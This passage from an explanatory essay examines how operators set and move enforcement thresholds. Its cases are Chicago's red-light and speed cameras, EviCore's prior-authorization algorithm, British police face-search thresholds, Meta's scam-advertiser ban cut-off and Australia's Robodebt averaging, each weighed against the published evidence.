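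Some of the administrative judges who hear appeals noticed the short yellow lights before the public did. One of them, Robert Sussman, said in August 2014 that he had seen evidence of yellows below 3 seconds at camera intersections and that he threw out 60 to 70 percent of the contested red-light tickets he heard, according to Chicagoist's *Audit Upholds Majority Of Red-Light Camera Tickets* (2014). Others dismissed tickets because the recorded yellow was under 3.0 seconds. In effect, the judges were still applying the old threshold after the city had changed it, and nobody had explained the new one to them. The city's lawyers responded to the dismissals by contacting the hearings department to arrange training on yellow-light times.

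On 22 September 2014 the transportation department told Xerox to stop processing these cases, and later made the halt permanent. It refused to refund the $100 tickets it had already issued, so whether drivers were fined for the same conduct could depend on when they did it.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General advised the city to go back to rejecting violations with yellow lights under 3.0 seconds or else put its policy in writing and publish it. It also suggested publishing settings such as the trigger speed and announcing every change to them on the department's website. Its other suggestions included releasing the reviewers' rules, any internal evaluations and the reasons for placing or removing each camera. The city began posting daily violation counts that September and built an early-warning system for unusual numbers of violations.

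### Ticket spikes, a broken detector and a bribery case

The inspector general's review had begun with a different problem, the more than 13,000 questionable tickets that the *Chicago Tribune* reported in July 2014. The tickets came from sudden spikes at 12 intersections, and the city found a likely cause at only three. At 119th and Halsted, the likely cause was the 2011 drop in trigger speed. Redflex's monthly checklist for technicians included verifying the trigger speed, but the surviving records do not show who restored it to 15 mph, or when.

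The 1,618 extra citations were worth at most about $162,000, whereas the 45,444 violations that the broken detector may have missed would have been worth about $4.5 million. Investigators estimated the missed violations by multiplying the difference between the daily averages under Xerox (32) and Redflex (4) by the 1,623 days the detector was broken. The estimate may be too high, since Xerox's radar could have caught more violations than the old detector would have, even in working order. Redflex's technicians seem to have known about the fault, because they skipped that lane in their monthly tests, and a city or vendor trying to maximize revenue from the cameras would surely have fixed it.

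For the other nine intersections, investigators ruled out laxer reviewing. They also ruled out heavier traffic, because violations per 1,000 vehicles had risen too. The erased maintenance records might have shown whether someone changed a setting, so their loss weakens the finding of no evidence of manipulation.

Most of the spike tickets went to drivers who had run the light, even where a camera setting had slipped. The city hired an accounting firm to review the photographs and videos, and Chicagoist reports that the firm found 126 of the 15,885 tickets invalid, less than 1 percent.

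Each month, city staff reviewed the ten cameras with the most citations and the ten with the fewest. They missed the spikes partly because they worked mainly on the cameras that recorded little or nothing. They told investigators that they saw their job as keeping the cameras running. Such checks are much better suited to finding lost tickets than extra ones, although these also missed a detector that was broken for more than four years.

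Redflex bribed John Bills, the city official who managed the cameras, to help it win and expand its contracts. This proven crime may lead people to suspect the worst about the programme's camera settings too. CBS News reports that Bills received $2,000 for every additional intersection and was sentenced to ten years in prison. Redflex's former chief executive, Karen Finley, was sentenced to 30 months, and the company agreed to pay the city $20 million.

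The bribes rewarded the installation of more cameras. Redflex earned a flat fee for each camera system, so it had a strong reason to want more intersections and little reason to tamper with the trigger speed. Bills retired in 2011, the year the trigger speed dropped, but nothing connects him to the change. The corruption is more relevant to where the city installed cameras. In 2013 the inspector general could not confirm the city's claim that it had chosen intersections mainly for their crash rates.

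### A longer grace period in 2017

On 20 March 2017 the city raised the grace period from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. It had paid Northwestern University $311,778 to review the programme, and the reviewers, Mahmassani and colleagues, had recommended 0.3 or 0.4 seconds. New York and Philadelphia already allowed 0.3 seconds, according to DNAinfo's *Red Light Rules Change As City Relaxes Time Allowed*.

The city expected the change to reduce its revenue. It had issued 586,415 red-light tickets in 2016, about 29 percent of them to drivers who entered the intersection between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds after the light turned red. Losing those roughly 170,000 tickets would cost the city about $17 million a year, assuming each driver would have paid $100.

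The Northwestern data suggest a smaller effect. Of the 1.35 million violations that Mahmassani and colleagues examined from 2010 to 2015, only about 11 percent occurred in the first 0.3 seconds of red. If that share had held in 2016, the loss would have been about $6.6 million. The two figures cover different years and sets of cameras, and violations in the first second of red became more common over the study period while violations overall fell. These factors may explain part of the gap, but probably not all.

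The city said it wanted to give the benefit of the doubt to well-intentioned drivers caught in the dilemma zone. This fits the timing, because a driver at 30 mph who cannot stop comfortably enters at most 0.2 seconds late. The longer grace period probably adds little risk. At the intersections in the study, the signals showed red in every direction for one or two seconds before the cross traffic got a green light, so a driver who entered 0.3 seconds late would usually have a clear road. The researchers also found that the longer grace period did not change which cameras they rated as effective, but they did not measure crashes before and after the change.

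The change gives up millions of dollars, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to raise revenue. The city may have wanted to repair the programme's reputation, which had become a problem for Mayor Rahm Emanuel. During the 2015 election campaign, after a rival promised to remove every red-light camera, Emanuel announced the removal of 50. Along with the longer grace period, the city planned to remove cameras from six intersections that had many violations but no matching fall in crashes.

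### Chicago lowers its speed-camera tolerance

Chicago may operate speed cameras only within an eighth of a mile of a school or park. Until March 2021, a driver received a $35 ticket at 10 miles per hour over the limit and a $100 ticket at higher speeds. The city then lowered the ticketing threshold to 6 mph over. Like the 2.9-second rule, this change affected people who were already breaking the law. But ProPublica reports that Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed it in public and the City Council approved it as part of the 2021 budget.

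The number of tickets immediately rose twelvefold, according to Axios' *Speed camera data offers mixed picture* (2022). Tucker and Thompson's *Speed Camera Ticketing Change* found that the city issued 1.5 million tickets and $45.6 million in fines in the first five months, more than double the fines of any recent full year. The Council Office of Financial Analysis' *Aldermanic Request* (2022) put speed-camera revenue at $78.21 million for all of 2021 and $32.04 million for 2022 up to July. Monthly revenue was therefore about 30 percent lower in 2022, even though the stricter threshold had applied for only ten months of 2021. Drivers may have slowed down, or more of them may have left their tickets unpaid.

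Lightfoot justified the change by pointing to traffic deaths, which rose from 96 in 2019 to 139 in 2020 by the city's count. Tucker and Thompson found that 5 of the 2019 deaths and 11 of the 2020 deaths occurred near a speed camera. Alderman Anthony Beale said the policy had everything to do with revenue. The transportation department replied that the low numbers near cameras showed that the cameras worked. Neither side's argument is very strong, because the camera zones cover only a small part of the city and would probably have few deaths whether or not the cameras worked.

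The stated reason may well have been sincere. Officials approved the change in a budget, which shows that they had thought about the money, but they could also have wanted safer streets. Because the process was open, opponents had a chance to fight the decision. Beale forced the issue back onto the council's agenda, and in July 2022 the council voted 26 to 18 against restoring the old threshold, according to 94.7 WLS. Nobody could have called a vote on the 2.9-second rule while it was in force, because the council did not know about it.

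There is little evidence on whether the lower threshold prevented crashes. In July 2022 ProPublica reported that no one had studied the question in depth. The city said that average speeds past the cameras had fallen by about 1 mph, and that tickets for going 11 mph or more over the limit fell by 15 percent in the first year. Axios found that crashes fell by 12.7 percent near speed cameras and 8.2 percent across the city, but fatal crashes rose by 114 percent near cameras and 44 percent elsewhere. So few people die near cameras each year that a handful of crashes can double the figure, which makes the 114 percent increase weak evidence about the policy's effect.

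The lower threshold applied to everyone, but its costs fell unevenly. *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022) found that low-income residents incurred late fees on 46 percent of their camera tickets from 2016 to 2019, compared with 17 percent for upper-income residents. If that pattern continued, late fees would often have raised the cost of a new $35 ticket for poorer drivers.

Operators can also raise the number of tickets by adding cameras. WBEZ (2024) reports that a camera on North Clark Street recorded the second-most violations of any Chicago speed camera in 2023, although it began operating only in late March. Rossi (2026), in *Chicago speed cameras ticket drivers every 48 seconds*, found that speed-camera tickets rose by nearly 26 percent after the city added 50 cameras, but revenue was lower than the city had projected. Talamonti (2026), in *Speed cameras ticket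 drivers every 48 seconds*, reports that the Illinois Policy Institute, the free-market think tank Rossi writes for, put the 2025 revenue at $64.2 million. That is less than the city collected in 2021 with fewer cameras.

Operators can also change the warning signs. The Australian state of New South Wales announced in late 2020 that it would remove the signs that warned drivers of mobile speed cameras, and later brought them back. Removing a sign does not change the speed at which a driver is fined, but fewer drivers slow down just before the camera. The effect on safety depends on whether they drive more slowly everywhere else because a camera could be anywhere.

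### Do the cameras prevent crashes?

The best Chicago studies suggest that the cameras make roads safer, though by less than the city's figures imply. The City of Chicago reports that by 2022, injury crashes at intersections with red-light cameras had fallen to 41 percent of their 2005 level. This comparison has no control group. Crashes can also fall because cars and roads improve, and cities tend to install cameras after several years of unusually high crash counts, which would probably have dropped anyway.

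Mahmassani and colleagues tried to remove both effects. Using data from 2005–2007 and 2010–2012, they compared 340 approaches at 85 intersections with red-light cameras to 236 similar approaches at intersections without them, and estimated how many crashes the camera intersections would have had without cameras. The camera intersections had about 10 percent fewer injury crashes than estimated. Crashes between turning or crossing vehicles, which tend to be the most serious, were 19 percent lower, while rear-end crashes were 14 percent higher, presumably because more drivers braked hard at yellow lights.

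Injury crashes also fell by about 25 percent between the two periods at the approaches without cameras, which is why the control group matters. The researchers attribute part of this decline to drivers who had become more careful because of cameras elsewhere, but crediting the cameras with the whole decline would be a mistake.

A comparison across cities supports the same conclusion. The rate of fatal red-light-running crashes fell by 35 percent in 14 US cities with cameras and by 14 percent in cities without them, according to an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study described in Streetsblog Chicago's *CDOT Tells Council Improved Red Light Cameras Might Mean More Tickets*. This evidence is weaker than the Northwestern study because cities that choose to install cameras may also do other things to improve safety.

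Sutton and Tilahun studied speed cameras at 101 locations, using a method similar to the Northwestern team's. They estimated that injury and fatal crashes were 12 percent lower in 2015–2017 than they would have been without cameras, a difference of 204 crashes. The most severe crashes fell by 15 percent. City officials cited this research to defend the 6 mph threshold, but the data end more than three years before that threshold took effect. The study is good evidence for having speed cameras, but it doesn't show whether they should start issuing tickets at 6 mph over the limit or at 10.

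Sutton and Tilahun also found little relationship between how many tickets a camera issued and how much it improved safety. According to ProPublica, crashes at 16 of the 101 locations were markedly higher than the researchers would have expected without a camera. Sutton and Tilahun advised the city to move or turn off the cameras that had not helped. In January 2022 city officials said they would not consider reducing the number of speed cameras, but by July they had stopped ruling it out.

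## Moving the cut-off on a confidence score

A traffic camera applies its limits to a speed or a time, which anyone with the recording can check. Many other systems apply a threshold to a confidence score, a computer's estimate of how likely it is that, for example, two photographs show the same face or an advertiser is a fraudster. No law sets this threshold, so the operator has more freedom to choose it than a city has to choose a speed limit. Former employees of EviCore, the medical review company, say it moved its threshold to refuse more care. British police moved theirs to get more suspects. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned money from suspicious advertisers and banned them only when it was nearly certain of fraud.

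### EviCore's dial

American health insurers often require doctors to get permission, known as prior authorization, before the insurer will pay for a scan or procedure. More than 100 insurers hire EviCore to decide these requests. EviCore's decisions cover about 100 million people, according to a 2024 investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum. The insurer Cigna has owned EviCore since 2018.

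An algorithm first estimates each request's chance of approval from the details that the doctor's office typed in. It automatically approves requests that score above a threshold, but it cannot refuse any. The rest go to EviCore's nurses and doctors, who compare them with the company's medical guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Some insiders call the algorithm "the dial" because EviCore can adjust it to send more or fewer requests to reviewers.

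Human review usually protects people, but at EviCore only a human can say no, so more review means more denials.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, the algorithm scores 500 at 95 percent or higher, 300 between 75 and 95 percent, and 200 below 75 percent. In the middle group, 20 requests are for care the patient does not need, as are 80 in the lowest group. Reviewers deny all of those, but they also wrongly deny 5 percent of the valid requests they see.

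| Threshold | Approved automatically | Sent to reviewers | Denied | Wrongly denied (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 800 | 200 | 86 | 6 |
| 95% | 500 | 500 | 120 | 20 |

Raising the threshold from 75 to 95 percent adds 300 reviews and 34 denials, of which 20 are correct and 14 are wrong. False positives more than triple, while total denials rise by 40 percent. Nearly all the added requests are good, so even a small reviewer error rate produces many wrongful denials. If reviewers made no mistakes, every extra denial would be correct.

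The main dispute is therefore over how accurate the reviewers and their guidelines are. Insurers cite studies that found 20 to 45 percent of some treatments to be wasteful or ineffective, which would justify a lot of reviewing. But a 2018 federal audit found that EviCore's outdated cancer guidelines had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients.

### Why EviCore would turn the dial

Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate. Others sign risk contracts, which make EviCore responsible for paying claims. If an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or splits it with the insurer. A former executive told ProPublica that margins on these contracts were far higher.

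Suppose each denial in the invented batch saves $1,000 and each review costs $40. The higher threshold then costs $12,000 in extra reviews and avoids $34,000 in care. EviCore gains $22,000 if it has a risk contract that lets it keep all the savings. If it is paid a flat rate, it loses the $12,000, so one might expect it to keep the threshold low.

But a company on a flat rate still has to get its contract renewed, and EviCore promised insurers $3 in savings for every $1 they spent on it. Several former employees said that when savings looked too small to prove the company's value, EviCore adjusted the algorithm without telling its clients. One, who had worked on the technology, said business leaders wanted to see enough impact to justify the contracts.

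Low savings are a poor reason to tighten a threshold, because they may mean the reviews are working. EviCore says doctors make fewer inappropriate requests once they know it is watching. In Vermont's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes, requests for heart scans fell by 38 percent in a little over a year. Doctors say such declines show how hard the company is to fight. But if EviCore is right, more of the remaining requests are appropriate, and an operator that tightens its threshold to maintain the number of denials will refuse more people who need care.

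Clients sometimes asked for a change themselves. A former employee said that Aetna and Cigna had requested "high touch" plans, which send more cases to reviewers. Aetna did not directly say whether it used such plans, and Cigna did not respond on that point. When doctors or employers complained about denials, insurers could also ask EviCore to be less strict, and it would adjust the algorithm to approve more requests. Complaints may well reveal real errors, so loosening the threshold in response can be reasonable, but the practice suggests that the threshold depended on who complained as well as on which requests needed a doctor's attention.

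A Cigna spokesperson, replying for EviCore, said that the company used algorithms only to speed up the approval of appropriate care and to reduce paperwork. The spokesperson said that the teams that develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers, and that doctors can appeal. EviCore also said that it bases decisions solely on its guidelines and interprets them the same way for every client. Even if all of this is true, it does not answer the former employees, because independent reviewers who apply the same guidelines to everyone will still deny more requests if more requests reach them.

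The available denial rates are not enough to tell whether EviCore moved its threshold. In Arkansas, EviCore has turned down almost 20 percent of requests in full or in part since 2021, compared with about 7 percent for federal Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. But EviCore specialises in expensive procedures, where one would expect more denials. Its denial rate for heart imaging in Vermont ranged from 6.1 percent in one three-month period to almost 15 percent in another. Either a change in the threshold or a change in what doctors requested could explain that variation.

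Tightening the threshold may not break any rules. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that arbitrarily changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standard. He was more troubled by contracts that pay a company for reducing claims, because the law requires the company to evaluate requests objectively.

### Police face searches in Britain

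British police use the Police National Database (PND) to identify people in pictures from sources such as security cameras and phones. Software from the German company Cognitec compares each picture with about 19 million custody photographs and returns those that score above a threshold. Police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office bought the software. However, a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, Jones (2026), in *Police*. Raising this threshold flags fewer people, whereas raising EviCore's sends more requests to the reviewers who can deny them.

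The Home Office had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute, to test the software. In another written answer, Jones said the ministry received draft findings of a potential bias in March 2024. Police chiefs heard in September that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller.

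The change lasted about a month. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites internal NPCC documents showing that the share of searches returning a potential match had fallen from 56 percent to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 such searches to 3,500. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed its decision.

According to the documents, the NPCC reversed the change for operational rather than financial reasons. It recorded that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias but had hurt "operational effectiveness", and that forces considered the results "of limited benefit". The police wanted leads, so the NPCC restored a setting that it knew was more biased.

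Few people outside policing knew about the bias. Ministers first learned of it in October 2024, and the Home Office published the test results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard about the bias only the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO said it was disappointed, since it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

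### Why false matches differ between groups

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the PND software by searching a database of about 180,000 photographs for matches to pictures of 401 volunteers. For some searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, to see whether the software would find it. For others, it contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any match was false.

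| Threshold | Right person found | False match: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Face recognition software scores how similar two pictures are. Pictures of different people usually score low, but a search through 180,000 photographs may turn up a close lookalike. If the software is worse at telling apart the faces of one group, pictures of different people in that group score higher, and more of them pass a threshold that is the same for everyone. A common cause is training the software on too few faces from that group, but the laboratory did not investigate the cause here.

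A higher threshold reduces false matches for every group but increases the ratio between groups. At 0.70, searches for Black women produced a false match about five times as often as searches for white women, whose rate was 14.9 percent. At 0.80, the ratio was about 100 because the rate for white women had fallen to 0.1 percent. The gap in percentage points still shrank, from about 57 to about 10. Percentage points matter more to people in the database because they determine how many people the software wrongly flags. The ratio of 100 is imprecise because the test included only 82 white women and a rate of 0.1 percent represents very few false matches.

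A false match harms someone whose photograph is already in the database, and that person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the suspect. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top false match if the pictures matched the demographics of police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men made up 27 percent of these false matches but about 7 percent of the arrests. White men made up 29 percent of the false matches and 69 percent of the arrests.

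The Home Office and the NPCC refused to disclose the threshold the police use, but the Home Office said that at this setting the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The PND holds roughly 100 times as many photographs as the test database, so each search has far more chances of finding a lookalike, and the police probably get more false matches than the table shows for the same threshold.

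### Were the lost leads any good?

The table shows that raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine in ten false matches but lost fewer than 2 percent of the true ones. At 0.90, the software still found the right person 92 percent of the time, though only 87 percent of the time for Black people.

The police, by contrast, lost three quarters of the searches that returned a potential match. If the software performed as it did in the laboratory, most of those lost matches must have been false. Suppose the right person was in the database in 15 percent of searches. A threshold of 0.90 would then return a match in about 14 percent of all searches, which is what the police got. The old threshold returned a match in 56 percent of searches, so nearly three quarters of those would have been for people who were not in the database.

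The other possibility is that real pictures are much worse than the laboratory's, which were generally of good quality. A blurred image from a security camera may score low even against the right person's photograph, and a high threshold would then remove many true matches. The laboratory warned that image quality might require a different threshold. Nobody has published how many of the lost leads had pointed to the right person, and that figure is needed to judge the reversal.

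The Home Office's main defence is that nobody acts on the software alone. A trained operator looks at every potential match and passes on those that seem right to an investigating officer, who must treat them as intelligence and find other evidence before acting. If these checks work, a false match takes up a few minutes of police time, while a missed match could leave a dangerous person free. This is a good argument for a low threshold. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches as of November 2025.

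The checks do not always work, however. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know the results were only intelligence, and that some made too few other enquiries before acting. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) adds that officers relied too heavily on the results in a small number of cases. The software also makes the reviewer's job harder because it picks the most similar faces out of 19 million, so even a false match may look a lot like the suspect.

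In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away after a PND search matched his photograph. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that Choudhury, who has a beard, said the suspect was clean-shaven, had lighter skin and looked about ten years younger. Thames Valley Police acknowledged that biased technology may have led to the arrest. But Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that the force denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves. This check was supposed to catch biased matches, and it failed. It is unclear whether the higher threshold would have spared Choudhury, because his match score is not public.

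Even before the inspection, two of the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee forces said in a statement for their association, the APCC, that forces had put the technology into use without adequate safeguards. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, said the reversal raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept bias.

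### The replacement algorithm

The PND's version of the software dates from 2020, and Cognitec has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia, as part of a £26 million national system. In December 2025 it expected operational tests in early 2026. In late March 2026 Jones said the tests would happen "in the coming months" and their results would inform any decision on a rollout. The inspectors still found bias in the algorithm they examined for their November report.

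A better algorithm should make it easier to choose a threshold, because the police would lose fewer true matches to avoid false ones, but they will still have to choose. The laboratory found that the new algorithm can run without statistically significant bias at some settings, but it may be biased at others. The Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds, so if forces complain about a lack of leads again, the NPCC could respond as it did in 2024. Newer software is not always free of bias. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between groups persist in the US government's latest tests, which check whether two pictures show the same person.

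Police who scan passers-by with live face recognition can also lower its threshold without a judge's approval, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised new legislation and an independent watchdog.

### Meta and suspected scammers

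While EviCore and the police had reasons to act against more people, Meta had a reason to act against fewer, because it stops earning money from advertisers it bans. In late 2025 Reuters published a series of articles based on internal Meta documents. The articles appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95 percent. If the estimates were accurate, about 900 out of 1,000 advertisers with a score of 90 percent would be fraudsters, and Meta would ban none of them based on the score. The formula for a neutral threshold gives 95 percent only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster alone.

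A high threshold has some justification, since a mistaken ban could ruin a small business that depends on Facebook for customers. But it is hard to see how that harm could be 19 times greater than the harm of leaving a fraudster active, when one fraudster can reach a huge number of people. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month in advertising revenue.

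Since 2024, Meta has charged higher prices to suspected fraudsters who fall below the threshold. Advertisers compete for space in an auction, and suspected fraudsters have to pay more to win. If a fraudster who used to buy 100 ads at $10 each now buys 60 at $14, users see 40 percent fewer of the ads, but Meta's revenue from them falls by only 16 percent, from $1,000 to $840. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the aim was to reduce scam advertising, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

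A surcharge is a sensible response to an uncertain score, because overcharging an honest advertiser does less harm than banning it. But a surcharge also earns the platform more per ad from a probable fraudster, which weakens the incentive to lower the threshold for a ban. In 2024, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke Meta's rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more for ads and kept selling them to it. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company.

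### A limit on what enforcement could cost

Meta also limited how much revenue its staff could give up. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of that year. Reuters calculated this as about $135 million. Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. If that share had stayed the same, the limit would have allowed the team to remove only about 1.5 percent of the revenue from such ads. Revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake also counted toward the limit.

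A limit like this can affect who is banned even if nobody touches the threshold. If the software gets better at finding fraudsters, the team reaches the limit sooner and then has to stop or act only on the cases that cost the least.

Stone said the 0.15 percent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but did not provide a corrected figure. He also said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

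The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from Meta's business in China, where companies can advertise to people abroad. In the second half of 2024, a special team used stricter enforcement to cut banned ads from 19 percent of Meta's Chinese revenue to 9 percent. Meta then paused the work and disbanded the team. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16 percent. Meta had also admitted new Chinese advertising agencies for part of this period, so disbanding the team may not explain the whole increase.

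A document from late 2024 attributed the pause to a change of strategy and a "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Stone replied that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had ordered staff to redouble efforts against scams everywhere. A staff discussion in May 2025 is better evidence of motive. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies whose accounts were running many of the banned ads. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

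Meta staff also compared the revenue with the likely penalties. They expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads that carried the most legal risk earned $3.5 billion every six months. Taiwan's regulators, however, required Meta to verify the identity of all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, and the company complied.

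Taiwan's digital ministry says its stricter rules cut investment scam ads by 96 percent over the past year. Some of the harm may have moved to other countries, where Meta showed the blocked ads more often. Meta's staff estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8 percent. Meta decided to verify them only where the law required it. Stone denied that the company acts only when forced and said 70 percent of its revenue now comes from verified advertisers.

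In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly exposed users to fraud and profited from scams. Meta strongly disagrees. The European Commission has sent Meta a formal request for information about scam ads. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 5.8 percent in 2027.

### How strong is the evidence?

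The police reversal is the best documented of these changes. The NPCC made the decision, and its own papers record what changed and when, how the number of matches was affected, and why forces objected. It had little reason to invent an explanation that makes it look bad. The Home Office responded to Wilding and Boffey by defending its safeguards and the new algorithm, without denying the reversal. Anyone can also check in the laboratory's published results that a lower threshold produces more false matches and larger gaps in percentage points. The main missing details are the two threshold values and the number of true leads lost.

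The Meta documents are good evidence that staff weighed revenue against enforcement, because employees wrote as much to one another. In the replies Reuters reports, Meta disputes what the documents mean but does not call them fake. However, outsiders have seen only what the reporters chose to describe, and a memo from one team may not reflect the company's policy. The documents also state the 95 percent threshold but do not show that anyone had moved it. The evidence of retuning after launch comes from the surcharge, the revenue limit and the end of the China team.

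The evidence is weakest for EviCore. Five former employees told ProPublica that the company could adjust the algorithm to send more requests to reviewers, and several described secret changes to increase savings. They had worked in different parts of the business, so they are less likely to have all been mistaken. But they spoke anonymously, and the published account gives no date, client or size for any secret change. EviCore probably did sometimes tighten the threshold to make its savings look better, but nobody outside the company can say how many patients lost care as a result.

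## Robodebt: removing the human check to reach a savings target

The Australian government replaced most of the human enquiries in its welfare system with an automated scheme nicknamed Robodebt. Those enquiries had protected people from debts they did not owe, whereas at EviCore, sending more requests to human reviewers led to more denials. A Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that Robodebt raised about 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against roughly 433,000 people.

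Most of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of what happened.

### When a mismatch was only a lead

The operator was the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) explains that the government had been matching benefit records with tax records since 1991. A mismatch is weak evidence of an overpayment because employers told the tax office what they had paid a person over a year or part of a year, while benefits depended on income in each fortnight. A student who worked all summer and claimed a benefit in winter could have a large mismatch without misreporting anything.

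Human Services therefore used mismatches to decide whom to investigate. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and asked the recipient about the difference. If the recipient couldn't explain it, the officer required the employer to supply more exact pay information. The department raised a debt, if at all, only after these steps.

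### What changed from 2015

The new scheme kept the data match but changed the steps after it, starting by removing the officer's enquiries. When a computer found a mismatch, the department wrote to the recipient and asked her to check her employer's figures on a website. It no longer asked the employer to confirm them. Staff still handled cases by hand in the 2015 pilot, but they too relied on the tax figures if nobody replied.

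The burden of proof moved to recipients, who had to show what they had earned in each fortnight, sometimes five years earlier, to avoid a debt. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and some former recipients never got the letter because they had moved. The department left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

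If the department received no payslips, the computer spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole financial year. It did the same if the recipient confirmed the total. Many people confirmed it because it was correct, and the website carried no warning that the department would average it. If the averaged income implied a smaller benefit than the recipient had received, the department claimed back the difference, often with a 10 percent penalty.

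The scheme made averaging the default. Before 2015, officers had used it rarely, and often after the recipient had agreed that it reflected her real income.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above $150. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and, with no income, claims the full $550 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She has reported everything correctly and received what she was entitled to.

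Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Averaging divides this by 26 and assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The supposed overpayment in each of those fortnights is:

0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $425

Over 13 fortnights this comes to $5,525, more than three quarters of the $7,150 she received. With the penalty, she owes $6,077.50.

Her tax record would look the same if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year and hidden it while claiming. In that case, she would owe the $5,525. Telling the two cases apart requires fortnightly pay records, which officers used to get from employers.

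The size of the false debt depends on the dates the employer gives and on how much she earned while she was working.

| Earnings in the 13 working fortnights | Period the employer reported | Income assigned to each benefit fortnight | False debt before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 each | The 13 fortnights she worked | $0 | $0 |
| $2,000 each | The whole year | $1,000 | $5,525 |
| $3,000 each | The whole year | $1,500 | $7,150 |

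Averaging does no harm in the first row, but employers did not have to report dates more precise than the financial year. In the last row, she has to repay her entire benefit. Under these simplified rules, the benefit falls to zero at an income of $1,250 a fortnight, so anyone whose employer reported $32,500 or more for the whole year would also have to repay all of it, however long they had been out of work.

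Human Services had good reason to expect many averaged debts. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots. The Royal Commission concluded that, on those results, 60 percent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online scheme, a higher share than the pilots had suggested.

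### A target of 866,857 reviews

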